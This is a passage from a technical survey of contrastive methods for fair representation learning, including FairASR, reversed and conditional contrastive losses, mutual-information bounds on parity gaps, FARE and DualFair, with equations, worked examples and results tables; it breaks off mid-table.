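Speech recognition has no small set of target labels either, because almost every recording has its own transcript. *FairASR* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two losses. One is the SimCLR loss, with a recording and a partly masked copy of it as the positive pair. The other is adversarial and applies SupCon behind a gradient reversal layer, with the speaker's demographic group as the label. The projection head learns to bring speakers from the same group together, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The model then trains on the transcripts as usual.

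The experiments use 22,946 short recordings from Fair-Speech, a dataset that includes speakers' demographic details. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The gap is the difference between the worst and best groups' error rates, divided by the worst group's rate. Each cell compares SimCLR's loss alone with *FairASR*.

| Category | Gap (%) | Worst-served group | Its word error rate (%) |
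|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 32.4 → 31.4 | 31 to 45 | 7.5 → 8.1 |
| Sex | 33.6 → 32.9 | Men | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Ethnicity | 53.3 → 48.9 | Black speakers | 8.9 → 9.5 |
| Socioeconomic background | 19.7 → 15.4 | Medium | 7.2 → 7.6 |
| First language | 16.7 → 12.2 | English | 6.8 → 7.2 |

All five gaps shrink, but errors rise for the worst-served group in every category and for 16 of the 18 groups overall. The gap between men and women shrinks only because Kim and colleagues divide the difference by a larger number; the difference itself grows from 2.7 to 2.8 points. They also point to the large gaps of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but Whisper makes fewer errors than *FairASR* for 17 of the 18 groups and the same number for the other, Black speakers.

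Other work on speech retains group information. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Mitigate Bias in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Giobergia and colleagues (2024) apply a contrastive loss at three levels: the task, the subgroup and the errors within a subgroup. They report less bias and better performance on two datasets in two languages. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) contrasts this method with *FairASR*, which also forms pairs by group but aims to remove group information. No shared benchmark shows which method is better, but when a speaker's group affects pronunciation, removing group information may also remove information that the recogniser needs.

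### What the pairs cost and when they pay

Labels are often the hardest requirement to meet. Linghu and colleagues trained on the BUPT data because the much larger WebFace260M lacks reliable ethnicity labels, and accepted lower recognition performance as a result. Once the labels exist, DeSCon adds less than 1% to the training time. The method makes sense where false matches do the most harm, for example in a police search, provided that the test set contains enough false matches to measure a difference.

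Mining takes more computing time. *SHaSaM* trains for 20 epochs in its main experiments, or about 40 according to an appendix, against 100 for FSCL, but choosing the images makes each step slower. The paper names this as its main limitation. Mining is most likely to be worth the extra computation when some groups in the data are very rare. For example, when groups combine sex and age, FSCL often runs out of valid negatives, and *SHaSaM* narrows the gap by 2.4 points.

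*FairContrast* doesn't require hard-pair mining or synthetic rows, but the user must specify which outcome is favourable and which group is privileged. It suits tabular data where demographic parity is the goal, such as lending data with untrustworthy labels. A hospital predicting mortality would have less reason to use it, because older patients die more often.

For speech, balanced data may be worth trying first. Elghazaly et al. (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, tested several methods on familiar data and three outside test sets. The method that was fairest on familiar data did worst on the outside sets. The benefits of demographic balancing carried over more consistently. The paper's contrastive method also gave stable improvements with little loss of accuracy, so it is useful when the training data can't be rebalanced.

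## Adding a second loss that mixes the sensitive groups

FSCL and the methods built on it change which samples the encoder compares. In the 2021 paper, Shen and colleagues instead keep cross-entropy and SupCon unchanged and add a second contrastive loss, which treats the sensitive attribute as the label and is subtracted from the total. All other samples in the batch stay in the denominator, so an anchor still has negatives when a data group is missing.

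### The reversed loss and the pairs it affects

The objective is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\big(L_{\text{SupCon}} - L_{\text{sens}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $L_{\text{sens}}$ has the same formula as SupCon, but its positives are the samples $S(i)$ that share the anchor's sex (or age group, or dialect). Minimising $L_{\text{sens}}$ would gather the women in one place and the men in another. The minus sign makes training do the opposite, so it pushes same-sex pairs apart and pulls mixed pairs together.

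The two contrastive losses have the same weight, the same temperature and the same denominator, which covers everyone else in the batch. When one is subtracted from the other, the denominators cancel exactly:

$$L_{\text{SupCon}} - L_{\text{sens}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i \Big( \underset{a \in S(i)}{\text{mean}}\; h_i \cdot h_a \;-\; \underset{p \in P(i)}{\text{mean}}\; h_i \cdot h_p \Big)$$

Training therefore lowers each anchor's average similarity to examples of the same sex and raises its average similarity to examples with the same label. For a woman with $y=1$ in the earlier batch of 20, the loss pulls the one man with $y=1$ towards her and pushes the one woman with $y=0$ away. The eight other women with $y=1$ are in both averages, and each average has nine members, so the pull and push on them cancel. The nine men with $y=0$ are in neither average.

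FSCL treats all these samples except the eight women as this method does, and it penalizes encoding sex by the same amount. In the batch of 20, encoding sex raises the mean of $L_{\text{SupCon}} - L_{\text{sens}}$ from −0.20 to 0.04, and in general the rise is again $2q\delta/\tau$. But FSCL pushes hardest on the negatives nearest to the anchor, whereas this method pushes equally on every same-sex sample.

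When there are many labels, the cancellation can let some of them overlap. In a large batch where sex and label are unrelated, the difference between the losses is lowest whenever each label occupies a single point and the vectors average to zero. With four labels, two can share one point and the other two the opposite point. Only cross-entropy then keeps the labels apart. Shen and colleagues also tried training the encoder on the two contrastive losses alone and adding the classifier afterwards. On a task with 28 professions, this version's accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 82.2% for plain cross-entropy. On a task with 12 activities, it was only 1.3 points less accurate than plain cross-entropy, perhaps because the network supplying its inputs had already learned those activities.

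### Results on four tasks

In all four tasks, the trainable encoder is a two-layer network on top of a larger frozen one. The first task is to predict the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as the sensitive attribute. The second is to detect hate speech, with the author's age as the sensitive attribute. The other two are to recognise professions from online biographies and activities from photographs, both with sex as the sensitive attribute.

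The comparison includes the system with three adversaries and INLP (iterative null-space projection). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. Each cell gives the accuracy, the true-positive-rate gap and the leakage to a linear probe, all in per cent or percentage points and averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Cross-entropy | INLP | Adversaries | Reversed loss |
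|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 72.1 / 40.2 / 85.8 | 72.8 / 36.8 / 68.2 | 74.5 / 30.6 / 82.0 | 75.8 / 13.9 / 55.8 |
| Hate speech | 85.0 / 18.0 / 62.7 | 83.8 / 13.4 / 56.8 | 84.0 / 17.3 / 58.4 | 83.6 / 13.5 / 52.8 |
| Professions | 82.2 / 16.7 / 99.2 | 79.4 / 15.5 / 92.8 | 79.7 / 16.8 / 71.4 | 81.7 / 16.8 / 75.2 |
| Activities | 59.0 / 11.8 / 72.8 | 57.4 / 10.5 / 60.1 | 58.4 / 10.6 / 67.3 | 57.1 / 10.4 / 64.4 |

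On tweets, the reversed loss is best on all three measures, and it takes only 1.5 times as long to train as cross-entropy. But INLP does about as well on hate speech and activities, and the reversed loss does not narrow the gap on professions.

Accuracy on tweets rises in large part because dialect correlates with sentiment in the skewed training set but not in the balanced test set. Shen and colleagues suggest that debiasing acts as regularisation, which makes the model more robust to this skew.

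If the test data had the same skew as the training data, with 80% of tweets fitting the training pattern, we estimate that accuracy would be about 84% with cross-entropy and 80% with the reversed loss. This assumes that the gap is the same for both sentiments, in which case a model trained with cross-entropy correctly classifies about 92% of the tweets that fit the pattern and 52% of those that don't, compared with about 83% and 69% for the reversed loss. On hate speech, where the training and test data do have the same distribution, the reversed loss is also less accurate than cross-entropy.

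The leakage of 55.8% also depends on the balanced test set. Under the same assumption, a probe on skewed data could infer the dialect from the predicted sentiment alone with about 72% accuracy.

Shen and colleagues attributed the poor result on professions to the number of classes and tested this by keeping only nurses and surgeons. With these two classes, the gap fell from 16.7 to 4.9 points, compared with 10.4 for the adversaries, and accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. In their 2022 paper, they varied the number of professions and measured how close each method came to perfect accuracy and fairness. The contrastive methods were among the best with two professions, comparable to the others with four or six, and the worst with eight.

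### Mixing across the batch or within each label

The 2022 paper gives the reversed loss in two forms. The parity form, given above, compares each anchor with the whole batch and aims for demographic parity. The opportunity form computes $L_{\text{sens}}$ among samples that share a target label, then averages over the labels. With two target labels, mixing the sensitive groups within each label amounts to equalized odds.

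Suppose a batch has 5 women, 3 of whom have $y=1$, and 5 men, 1 of whom has $y=1$. The base rates are then 60% for women and 20% for men. Suppose also that the anchor for the reversed term is a woman with $y=1$.

| Other samples | Number | Parity form | Opportunity form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with $y=1$ | 2 | Pushes away | Pushes away |
| Women with $y=0$ | 2 | Pushes away | Ignores |
| Man with $y=1$ | 1 | Pulls closer | Pulls closer |
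| Men with $y=0$ | 4 | Pulls closer | Ignores |

Four of the five men whom the parity form pulls towards her have a different label from hers. If an encoder outputs only the label, as two opposite points, women and men with the same label share a point, so the opportunity form has no difference between the sexes left to remove. The parity form still does, because 60% of the women but only 20% of the men are at the first point.

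Moving two of the men with $y=0$ to the first point would put 60% of each sex there. The average similarity between people of the same sex would fall from 0 to −0.2, which is the aim of the parity form. But the average similarity between people with the same label would fall from 1 to 0.36, so the combined contrastive loss would rise. So the parity form does not achieve demographic parity in this batch at the equal weights that Shen and colleagues use. If the base rates were equal, the label-only encoder would satisfy both forms.

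On tweets, the parity form reached 75.8% accuracy with a gap of 11.9 points, and the opportunity form reached 74.1% with a gap of 15.9. The opportunity form therefore did worse on the measure it targets. This may be partly because its formula divides by the number of target labels, so at equal weights each anchor counts half as much in the mixing term as in SupCon. On the profession task, which has 28 labels, each anchor counts one twenty-eighth as much, and neither form narrowed the gap by more than 0.1 points.

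The 2022 experiments also weaken the case against adversarial training. It left a gap of 9.6 points on tweets, down from 30.6 in 2021 and smaller than that of either contrastive form, at an accuracy of 75.6%. Shen and colleagues had changed how they chose each method's settings. They now picked the model closest to perfect accuracy and fairness, where before they had picked the fairest model among those near the highest accuracy. The parity form kept one clear advantage, which was lower leakage even to a non-linear probe (54.2%, against 78.8% for adversarial training).

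Newer methods have narrowed the gap further without lowering leakage. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) trains one network to predict the sensitive attribute, freezes it, and penalises statistical dependence between its vectors and the classifier's. On tweets, the gap was 8.6 points, with 75.2% accuracy and 86.9% leakage. On professions, the gap was 11.0 points, compared with 15.7 for the parity form. Practitioners who care only about the classifier's errors would now choose this method over the reversed loss, but those who publish the vectors might not because of the leakage.

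### Separating people within each data group

*Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Shand and colleagues, 2022) starts from equalized odds and derives its losses from information theory. The goal is therefore a low $I(h;s \mid y)$, the information that a representation carries about the sensitive attribute once the label is known.

They make two versions of each text, for example by replacing words with synonyms or by translating the text into German and back. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the two vectors. If the encoder has aligned the versions well, each vector almost determines the other once the label is known. Chi and colleagues express this as an entropy (remaining uncertainty) of at most $\epsilon$ and prove that

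$$\Big|\, I(h;s \mid y) - \big[\, I(h;h' \mid y) - I(h;h' \mid s, y)\,\big] \Big| \le \epsilon$$

The first term in the brackets is the information that the two vectors share among people with the same label. Part of it may concern sex, since both versions come from the same person. The second term is the information they share among people with the same label and the same sex, so sex can't contribute to it. The difference between the two terms is the information that the vectors contain about sex.

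A fair encoder should therefore make the first term small and the second large. For the first, Chi and colleagues minimise SupCon, which makes all texts with the same label similar. For the second, they minimise a new loss, which they call CS-InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N} \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in D(i)} \exp(h_i \cdot h_a/\tau)}$$

Here $j(i)$ is the other version of text $i$, and $D(i)$ contains all other texts and versions in the anchor's data group. The loss keeps the two versions together and pushes the rest of the data group away. The versions are already very similar, so encoding sex would mainly make the anchor more similar to its negatives, which raises the loss. Dividing by $|D(i)|$ also gives every data group nearly the same total weight, as in FSCL+, although the SupCon term still gives large groups more weight.

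The total loss is $L_{\text{SupCon}} + \lambda L_{\text{CS}}$. The two terms conflict, because SupCon gathers all texts with the same label at a point and CS-InfoNCE spreads out each data group. The weight $\lambda$ controls how far the groups spread. Chi and colleagues describe an ideal case in which all texts with the same label collapse to a point and both losses are zero, but this is impossible if a data group contains more than one text. If a data group has ten identical vectors, for example, each anchor's CS-InfoNCE loss before weighting is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

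The theory motivates these losses but does not guarantee the result. The proof requires entropy to be non-negative, which is always true for discrete values but not for continuous vectors. The step from the first term to SupCon also assumes that the similarity of two vectors is proportional to the probability that one is an altered version of the other.

### Toxic comments and professions

Chi and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, training all of BERT (a standard language model) along with a small classifier. The first dataset has 42,906 online comments that human raters scored for toxicity. Its sensitive attribute is whether a comment mentions a Black identity, regardless of who wrote it. The second is the collection of 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions.

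The fairness measure adds the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates. With two groups, this is twice the EO gap. For professions, it also sums these differences over all 28, so its values are far larger than the gaps that Shen and colleagues report.

Raising $\lambda$ narrowed the gap on both datasets but somewhat lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Training the encoder first and then the classifier worked better than training them together. This two-stage version and INLP had the best trade-offs overall. On the comments dataset, the two-stage version had the smaller gap at F1 scores around 0.58, but INLP was better between 0.62 and 0.64. The adversarial methods were less stable and consistently worse, even though Chi and colleagues had adapted them to equalized odds.

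INLP's results depended heavily on the encoder it started from. It hardly reduced the bias when Chi and colleagues gave it the encoder from the last training epoch instead of the one with the lowest validation loss. The contrastive method gave similar results across four temperatures, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and several ways of altering the texts.

These experiments cover only two groups at a time, and the data record sex as binary. Chi and colleagues expect difficulty with combinations such as sex and ethnicity, because a batch may contain too few negatives from the same data group. They suggest storing vectors from earlier batches. The problem already arises with 28 professions and two sexes, where a batch of 256 biographies contains on average fewer than five from each of the 56 data groups. If a biography is the only one from its data group, its CS-InfoNCE loss is zero, so it adds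 nothing to this part of the training.

### A bound for every later classifier

None of these losses tells a data owner how unfair a future classifier could be. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that the mutual information between the representation and the attribute limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier that uses only the representation. For two groups, a slightly weaker but simpler form of their theorem is

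$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2\, I(h;s)}{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in positive prediction rates and $\pi$ is the share of one group. With equal groups and 0.02 nats of information (the unit for natural logarithms), the gap cannot exceed 40 percentage points.

The theorem's bound is looser than necessary because its proof uses the total absolute difference between the two groups' distributions, and a classifier can exploit at most half of that. Correcting this step halves the bound to 20 points, which is almost exact, since a gap of 20 points requires at least 0.0201 nats.

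The bound also shows how much information must be removed to approach parity when base rates differ. With base rates of 60% and 20%, the true label alone carries 0.086 nats about sex. An owner who wants to guarantee a gap of at most 20 points must therefore remove most of that information.

To limit $I(h;s)$ during training, Gupta and colleagues write it as a difference:

$$I(h;s) = I(h;x) - I(h;x \mid s)$$

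The first term measures how much the vector reveals about the input, and the second measures how much it reveals about the input once the group is known. The first minus the second equals $I(h;s)$ because the vector depends only on the input and random noise. They replace the first term with an upper bound, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from a standard normal distribution. They replace the second with a contrastive lower bound, for which a network learns to match a person's input to that person's vector among vectors from the same sensitive group. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives an upper bound on $I(h;s)$.

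The negatives thus come from the anchor's own group, as in FSCL, but for a different reason. The contrastive term keeps whatever distinguishes one woman from another, and the first term penalises all other information, including sex. A third term rewards information about the label beyond what sex provides. Rewarding all information about the label would conflict with fairness, and in Gupta and colleagues' experiments it gave lower accuracy at the same level of parity.

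They compared the method with five others on Adult, with sex as the attribute, and on Heritage Health, with nine age groups. They scored each method by the share of possible combinations of parity and accuracy that it could reach. The contrastive method scored 0.307 on Adult, where the next best score was 0.251, and 0.319 on Heritage Health, where the next best was 0.202. Its score also depended less on the choice of later classifier. On Adult, it stayed between 0.246 and 0.327 with five kinds of classifier, while the score of the adversarial method by Madras and colleagues fell from 0.264 with a support vector machine to 0.089 with a random forest.

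### What the estimate leaves open

An adversary's success gives only a lower bound on $I(h;s)$, because a better adversary might find more information. Gupta and colleagues found this weakness in two published adversarial methods. A network trained on the original vectors could not predict sex, but the same kind of network succeeded after they rescaled each number in the vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reversed loss has the same weakness, because a contrastive loss also gives only a lower bound. Shen and colleagues write that flipping its sign "intuitively" reduces the mutual information, but the reversed loss would miss the earlier case in which the women's vectors point north or south and the men's east or west, because average similarities there reveal almost nothing about sex.

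The estimate by Gupta and colleagues is an upper bound on $I(h;s)$ only when the contrastive term has a weight of 1. In their main experiments they set the weight to 2 because this gave better trade-offs. If the first term is 3 nats and the contrastive term is 2.5 nats, a weight of 1 gives a bound of 0.5 nats. A weight of 2 gives −2, which cannot be an upper bound because $I(h;s)$ is never negative. An owner who trains with the higher weight must recompute the bound with a weight of 1 afterwards.

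Even the correct bound may be too loose to help. With two equal groups, an $I(h;s)$ of 0.5 nats allows a gap of 100 points, so the two terms have to agree to within a few hundredths of a nat for the guarantee to be useful. The contrastive term cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of vectors it compares, which is 4.2 nats for 64 people. If the true value is higher, the estimate of $I(h;s)$ is too high by at least the difference. With more than two groups, the guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 5% of the population, guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 points requires an $I(h;s)$ of no more than about 0.00005 nats under the theorem as published.

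*FairSplit* (2026) bounds the parity gap using HSIC, a measure of dependence computed from the classifier's outputs and the group labels, so it does not need to estimate mutual information. The gap is at most 2.8 times the square root of HSIC for two groups of equal size, and the factor rises to 14.9 if one group makes up 5% of the population. The bound applies only to the classifier whose outputs are used to compute HSIC, so it may not hold for classifiers built later.

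All these bounds apply to the population, but the owner has only a sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, note that estimates from the training data can be too low because the encoder has overfitted to those people. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) bounds this error for predictions with a fixed number of possible values. In the best case, with two predictions, two groups and 30,000 people, the expected total difference between the sample's proportions and the population's is at most 0.014. The bound grows with the number of possible values. For a vector of eight numbers, each rounded to one of two values, it is 1.74 out of a possible 2.

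Luo and colleagues therefore test the finished encoder on people outside its training data. They train an adversary to predict the attribute from the vectors, then use its predictions for these held-out people to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in prediction rates between the groups. If the upper end of the interval exceeds the user's limit, the procedure returns no encoder. On three datasets, each of six competing methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of cases or predicted less accurately. The test accounts for sampling error, but its guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, so an owner who uses it should at least try several kinds of adversary, on both raw and rescaled vectors.

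## Training without target labels

FSCL, the reversed loss and most related methods need a target label for every training sample. A data owner who trains one encoder for many later tasks cannot supply these labels, because the tasks are still unknown. A hospital, for example, may know every patient's sex and age, but not which diagnoses other departments will want to predict from the encoded scans. Without them, the only ready-made positive is another view of the same input, as in SimCLR, so a designer can either restrict the negatives or build a different positive.

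### Negatives from the anchor's own group

*Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma et al., 2021) restricts the negatives to samples with the anchor's value of $s$. In SimCLR, encoding sex helps to separate a woman's positive from the men among her negatives. If all her negatives are women, encoding sex doesn't help. Each training step updates the encoder on a batch of samples that share one value of $s$, and the next step uses another value.

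For a batch of $n$ samples with the same $s$, the loss, called conditional InfoNCE, is

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(f(h_i, h'_i, s))}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(f(h_i, h'_j, s))}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the vectors of two views of sample $i$. A small network takes each vector and $s$ as input and outputs a new vector, and $f$ is the cosine similarity of the two outputs divided by the temperature. Weak-conditional InfoNCE, a version that needs less computation, leaves $s$ out of the small network.

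Averaged over the values of $s$, $-L_{\text{cond}}$ never exceeds $I(h;h' \mid s)$, the information that the two views share once $s$ is known. Likewise, the negative of the ordinary InfoNCE loss never exceeds $I(h;h')$. If the vectors reveal $s$ completely, $I(h;h')$ exceeds $I(h;h' \mid s)$ by the entropy of $s$, which is 0.69 nats for two equally common sexes. Conditioning on $s$ removes this gain from encoding sex.

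However, it adds no penalty for encoding $s$, because no positive comes from another group, as in face recognition. Every comparison is within one group, so rotating all the women's vectors together need not change the loss, even if this moves them to a part of the space that contains no men. The version that needs less computation may even leave a small reward for encoding $s$, because its upper limit is usually below $I(h;h' \mid s)$ but equals it if the vectors contain $s$.

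Tsai and colleagues tested conditioning without any other fairness term by training encoders on 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers, with the speaker's identity as $s$. A linear classifier then recognised the speaker 93.4% of the time with the ordinary loss, 71.2% with conditional InfoNCE and 72.0% with the version that needs less compute. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the representations still contained most of the information about the speaker. Accuracy at recognising phonemes, the sounds that make up words, rose from 63.6% to 64.3%.

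### German Credit and Adult

For tabular data, the same paper combines the conditional loss with a cap of 0.1 on the mutual information between the vector and $s$. As in Gupta and colleagues' method, a network matches each person's row to that person's vector, choosing among vectors from the same group. The sensitive attribute is age in German Credit and sex in Adult. The earlier method L-MIFR also maximises the information the vector carries about the row once $s$ is known, but does so by reconstructing the row. Each cell gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points, then the AUROC.

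| Loss, all with the cap | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 4 / 0.56 | 23 / 0.62 |
| L-MIFR | 2 / 0.61 | 7 / 0.68 |
| Conditional InfoNCE | 2 / 0.62 | 6 / 0.69 |
| Weak-conditional InfoNCE | 2 / 0.62 | 6 / 0.68 |

All four methods have the same cap, so the large improvement over ordinary InfoNCE on Adult comes from conditioning. The contrastive form matters much less, since L-MIFR does almost as well. The German Credit test set has only 100 people, too few for a difference of 2 points to mean much.

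*DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reran conditional InfoNCE on the Adult dataset. With sex as the attribute, the gap was 8.8 points and the AUROC was 0.83, compared with 19.3 points and 0.91 for logistic regression on the original rows. With race, which has five categories, the gap was 18.5 points, compared with 8.7 for logistic regression. Small categories may partly explain the larger gap.

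### FSCL without target labels

Park and colleagues adapted FSCL to photographs without target labels. The positive is another crop of the anchor's photograph, and the denominator contains only samples with the anchor's sex. This is almost the same loss as weak-conditional InfoNCE, and it has no cap on mutual information. Park and colleagues tested it on CelebA with attractiveness as the later task.| Method | EO gap | Accuracy |
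|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 29.4 | 75.7 |
| SimCLR with GRL | 21.9 | 72.3 |
| Label-free FSCL | 14.8 | 74.6 |

Without target labels, FSCL has half the fairness gap of SimCLR and is 1.1 points less accurate. It is both fairer and more accurate than the adversarial method. It is 4.5 points less accurate than FSCL with target labels, but the missing labels account for this difference and the fairness method does not add to it, since SimCLR is 4.8 points less accurate than SupCon, which uses target labels.

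The gap halved even though the loss never penalises encoding sex. A network has limited capacity and training time, so it probably learns less about a feature that does not help lower the loss. Because the same network processes all the photographs, it also tends to represent a smile or a hairstyle similarly in women and men. Neither tendency is guaranteed, so an auditor still needs to probe the vectors for information about sex.

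### Rare, combined and continuous attributes

Conditioning needs enough samples with the same value of $s$. With $n$ such samples, $-L_{\text{cond}}$ cannot exceed $\log n$, as with other contrastive bounds. This limit is 5.5 nats for 256 samples, 0.7 for two and zero for one. A continuous attribute gives almost every sample its own value, and combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. For example, ten age bands, two sexes and five ethnicities make 100 groups, some of which may have only a handful of members in the whole dataset.

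The size of each group matters more than the number of groups. On Heritage Health, Tsai and colleagues split 60,000 patients into 18 groups by combining nine age bands with two sexes, but the groups still averaged more than 3,000 patients each. Conditional InfoNCE reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary loss. Tsai and colleagues did not report a parity gap for this dataset.

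A simple way to handle continuous attributes is to divide their values into clusters. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* on ColorMNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. Colour stands in for a sensitive attribute, and a larger error in predicting it from the vectors means they contain less colour information. Digit accuracy was 82.1% and colour error 56.3 with 3 clusters, 85.9% and 64.9 with 10, and 84.2% and 65.1 with 20. Colours still vary within wide clusters, which helps the encoder identify the positive by its colour, but narrow clusters supply fewer negatives.

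Their alternative keeps the whole batch and weights each sample by how close its $s$ is to the anchor's. If the anchor is 80 years old, people between 70 and 90 count most. Writing $e_{ij}$ for the exponential of the similarity between anchor $i$ and the other view of sample $j$, the loss for a batch of $b$ samples is

$$L_{\text{kernel}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{e_{ii}}{e_{ii} + (b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}, \qquad W = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} K$$

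$K$ is a table of similarities between the samples' values of $s$, computed with a kernel (a similarity function) that the user chooses. $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and $w_{ij}$ are the entries of $W$. The weighted sum estimates the average $e_{ij}$ for samples with exactly the anchor's $s$.

The constant $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully because the sum includes the anchor's own positive. Suppose a batch has two people aged 30 and 32 and two aged 70 and 72, with a kernel value of 0.9 within each pair, 0 between the pairs, and 1 for each person with themselves. If the 30-year-old is the anchor and $\lambda = 1$, the anchor's positive has a weight of 0.37, the 32-year-old has 0.28, and the older two have zero. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the positive has 0.95 and the 32-year-old has only 0.04. The loss then compares the positive mostly with itself, so the encoder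 learns very little.

On ColorMNIST, kernel weighting did about as well as 10 clusters, with 86.4% accuracy and a colour error of 64.7. The choice of kernel seemed to matter more. The colour error ranged from 57.6 to 72.8 over four kernels, although it also varied widely between runs. With kernel weighting, the user has to choose a kernel instead of the number of clusters.

Tsai and colleagues found better evidence for the method in photographs of 200 bird species, using 312 descriptive attributes to choose positives instead of negatives. Nearly every photograph had its own combination of attributes. Clustering gave 20.6% accuracy and kernel weighting gave 29.9%. But the kernel's width was critical, and with one common kernel, accuracy was 32.2% at a good width and 3.0% at a bad one.

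### Weights that the network learns

A fixed kernel decides in advance how much each difference in $s$ matters. Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, learn this instead with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to weight their inputs. Their method, FARE (fairness-aware attention), has the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{e_{ii}}{e_{ii} + \sum_{j} p_{ij}\, e_{ij}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q s_i)\cdot(W_K s_j)/\rho\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((W_Q s_i)\cdot(W_K s_k)/\rho\big)}$$

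The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are trained along with the encoder, and $\rho$ is a temperature. SparseFARE also sorts the batch into buckets with a hashing method that usually puts similar values of $s$ together, and it gives zero weight to samples outside the anchor's bucket and the adjacent ones.

The next table compares these methods on ColorMNIST and CelebA. The CelebA task is to predict attractiveness, with sex and age combined as the sensitive attribute. Its EO gap is the largest gap between any two of the four groups, so it is not comparable with the averages that Park and colleagues report.

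| Method | ColorMNIST accuracy | Colour error | CelebA accuracy | CelebA EO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.1 | 48.8 | 77.7 | 39.6 |
| Cosine kernel | 86.4 | 64.7 | 70.2 | 22.4 |
| Polynomial kernel | 86.7 | 61.3 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
| FARE | 85.7 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 23.5 |
| SparseFARE | 86.4 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 18.7 |

SparseFARE removes the most colour and has the smallest gap on CelebA. FARE is more accurate than the kernel methods on CelebA but less fair than all five kernels that Nielsen and Nguyen tried.

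The way FARE trains its weights may explain this. Training adjusts the matrices to lower the loss, and the easiest way to do that is to put weight on negatives that are already far from the anchor. Suppose the anchor is a woman whose similarity is 0.3 with another woman and −0.3 with a man. At a temperature of 0.5, the other woman contributes 1.82 to the denominator per unit of weight and the man 0.55. Training then shifts weight to the man, which is the opposite of conditioning on sex. The buckets in SparseFARE limit this shift because they depend only on $s$. Nielsen and Nguyen did not test this explanation, but they removed another matrix that attention normally has, because adjusting it could have lowered the loss without improving the encoder.

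Buckets can also be too narrow. On ColorMNIST, restricting attention to the anchor's own bucket removed three quarters of the negatives. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.9% and the colour error fell from 74.0 to 58.2, so the vectors contained more colour information.

CelebA is a weak test of methods designed for sensitive values with few examples, because sex and age form only four groups. Even the smallest group, older women, would supply about 35 of the 512 photographs in an average batch, so exact conditioning should work. The paper does not test exact conditioning with full sensitive labels, although it lists methods that use only some of those labels. Kernel weighting has to invert a matrix, but for a batch of 512 this takes fewer operations, by a rough count, than running one photograph through a ResNet-18. Avoiding the inversion therefore saves little computation, although the paper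 presents this saving as an advantage of FARE.

### Counterfactual versions as positives

In FSCL, the penalty for encoding sex comes from positives of the other sex. Without target labels, a designer cannot find such positives in the data, so DualFair generates them. For each row of a table, it produces a counterfactual meant to describe the same person with a different value of $s$.

The generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses a row into a vector $u$, and its decoder network reconstructs the row from $u$ and $s$. Adversarial training removes as much information about $s$ from $u$ as possible. The decoder produces a woman's counterfactual from her $u$ with $s$ set to "male". Another term in the generator's loss encourages a row to return to its original form when $s$ is changed and then changed back.

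DualFair then trains a second encoder $F$, which produces the final vectors, with the fairness loss

$$L(x) = \lVert F(x) - F(x_{\text{cf}}) \rVert + \text{SWD}\big(\{F(x') : x' \in \mathcal{B}_s\},\, \mathcal{N}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual, $\mathcal{B}_s$ contains the other rows in the batch, all with the same $s$ as $x$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a fixed Gaussian distribution. SWD, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. The distance to the counterfactual brings matching women and men together. The SWD term gives every group the same distribution of vectors, which would make $s$ unrecoverable if it succeeded completely. To preserve useful information, DualFair also trains one branch of the network to predict the vector of an intact row from a copy in which another person's values replace half of the non-sensitive ones.

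Han and colleagues compared DualFair with other methods on six datasets. The table shows results for the four classification tasks, with sex as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS contains data on reoffending, and LSAC contains law school data. Each cell gives the AUROC, the parity gap and the counterfactual gap, which is the average difference in prediction between a person and that person's counterfactual. Both gaps are in percentage points.

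| Dataset | Original rows | Conditional InfoNCE | DualFair |
|---|---|---|---|
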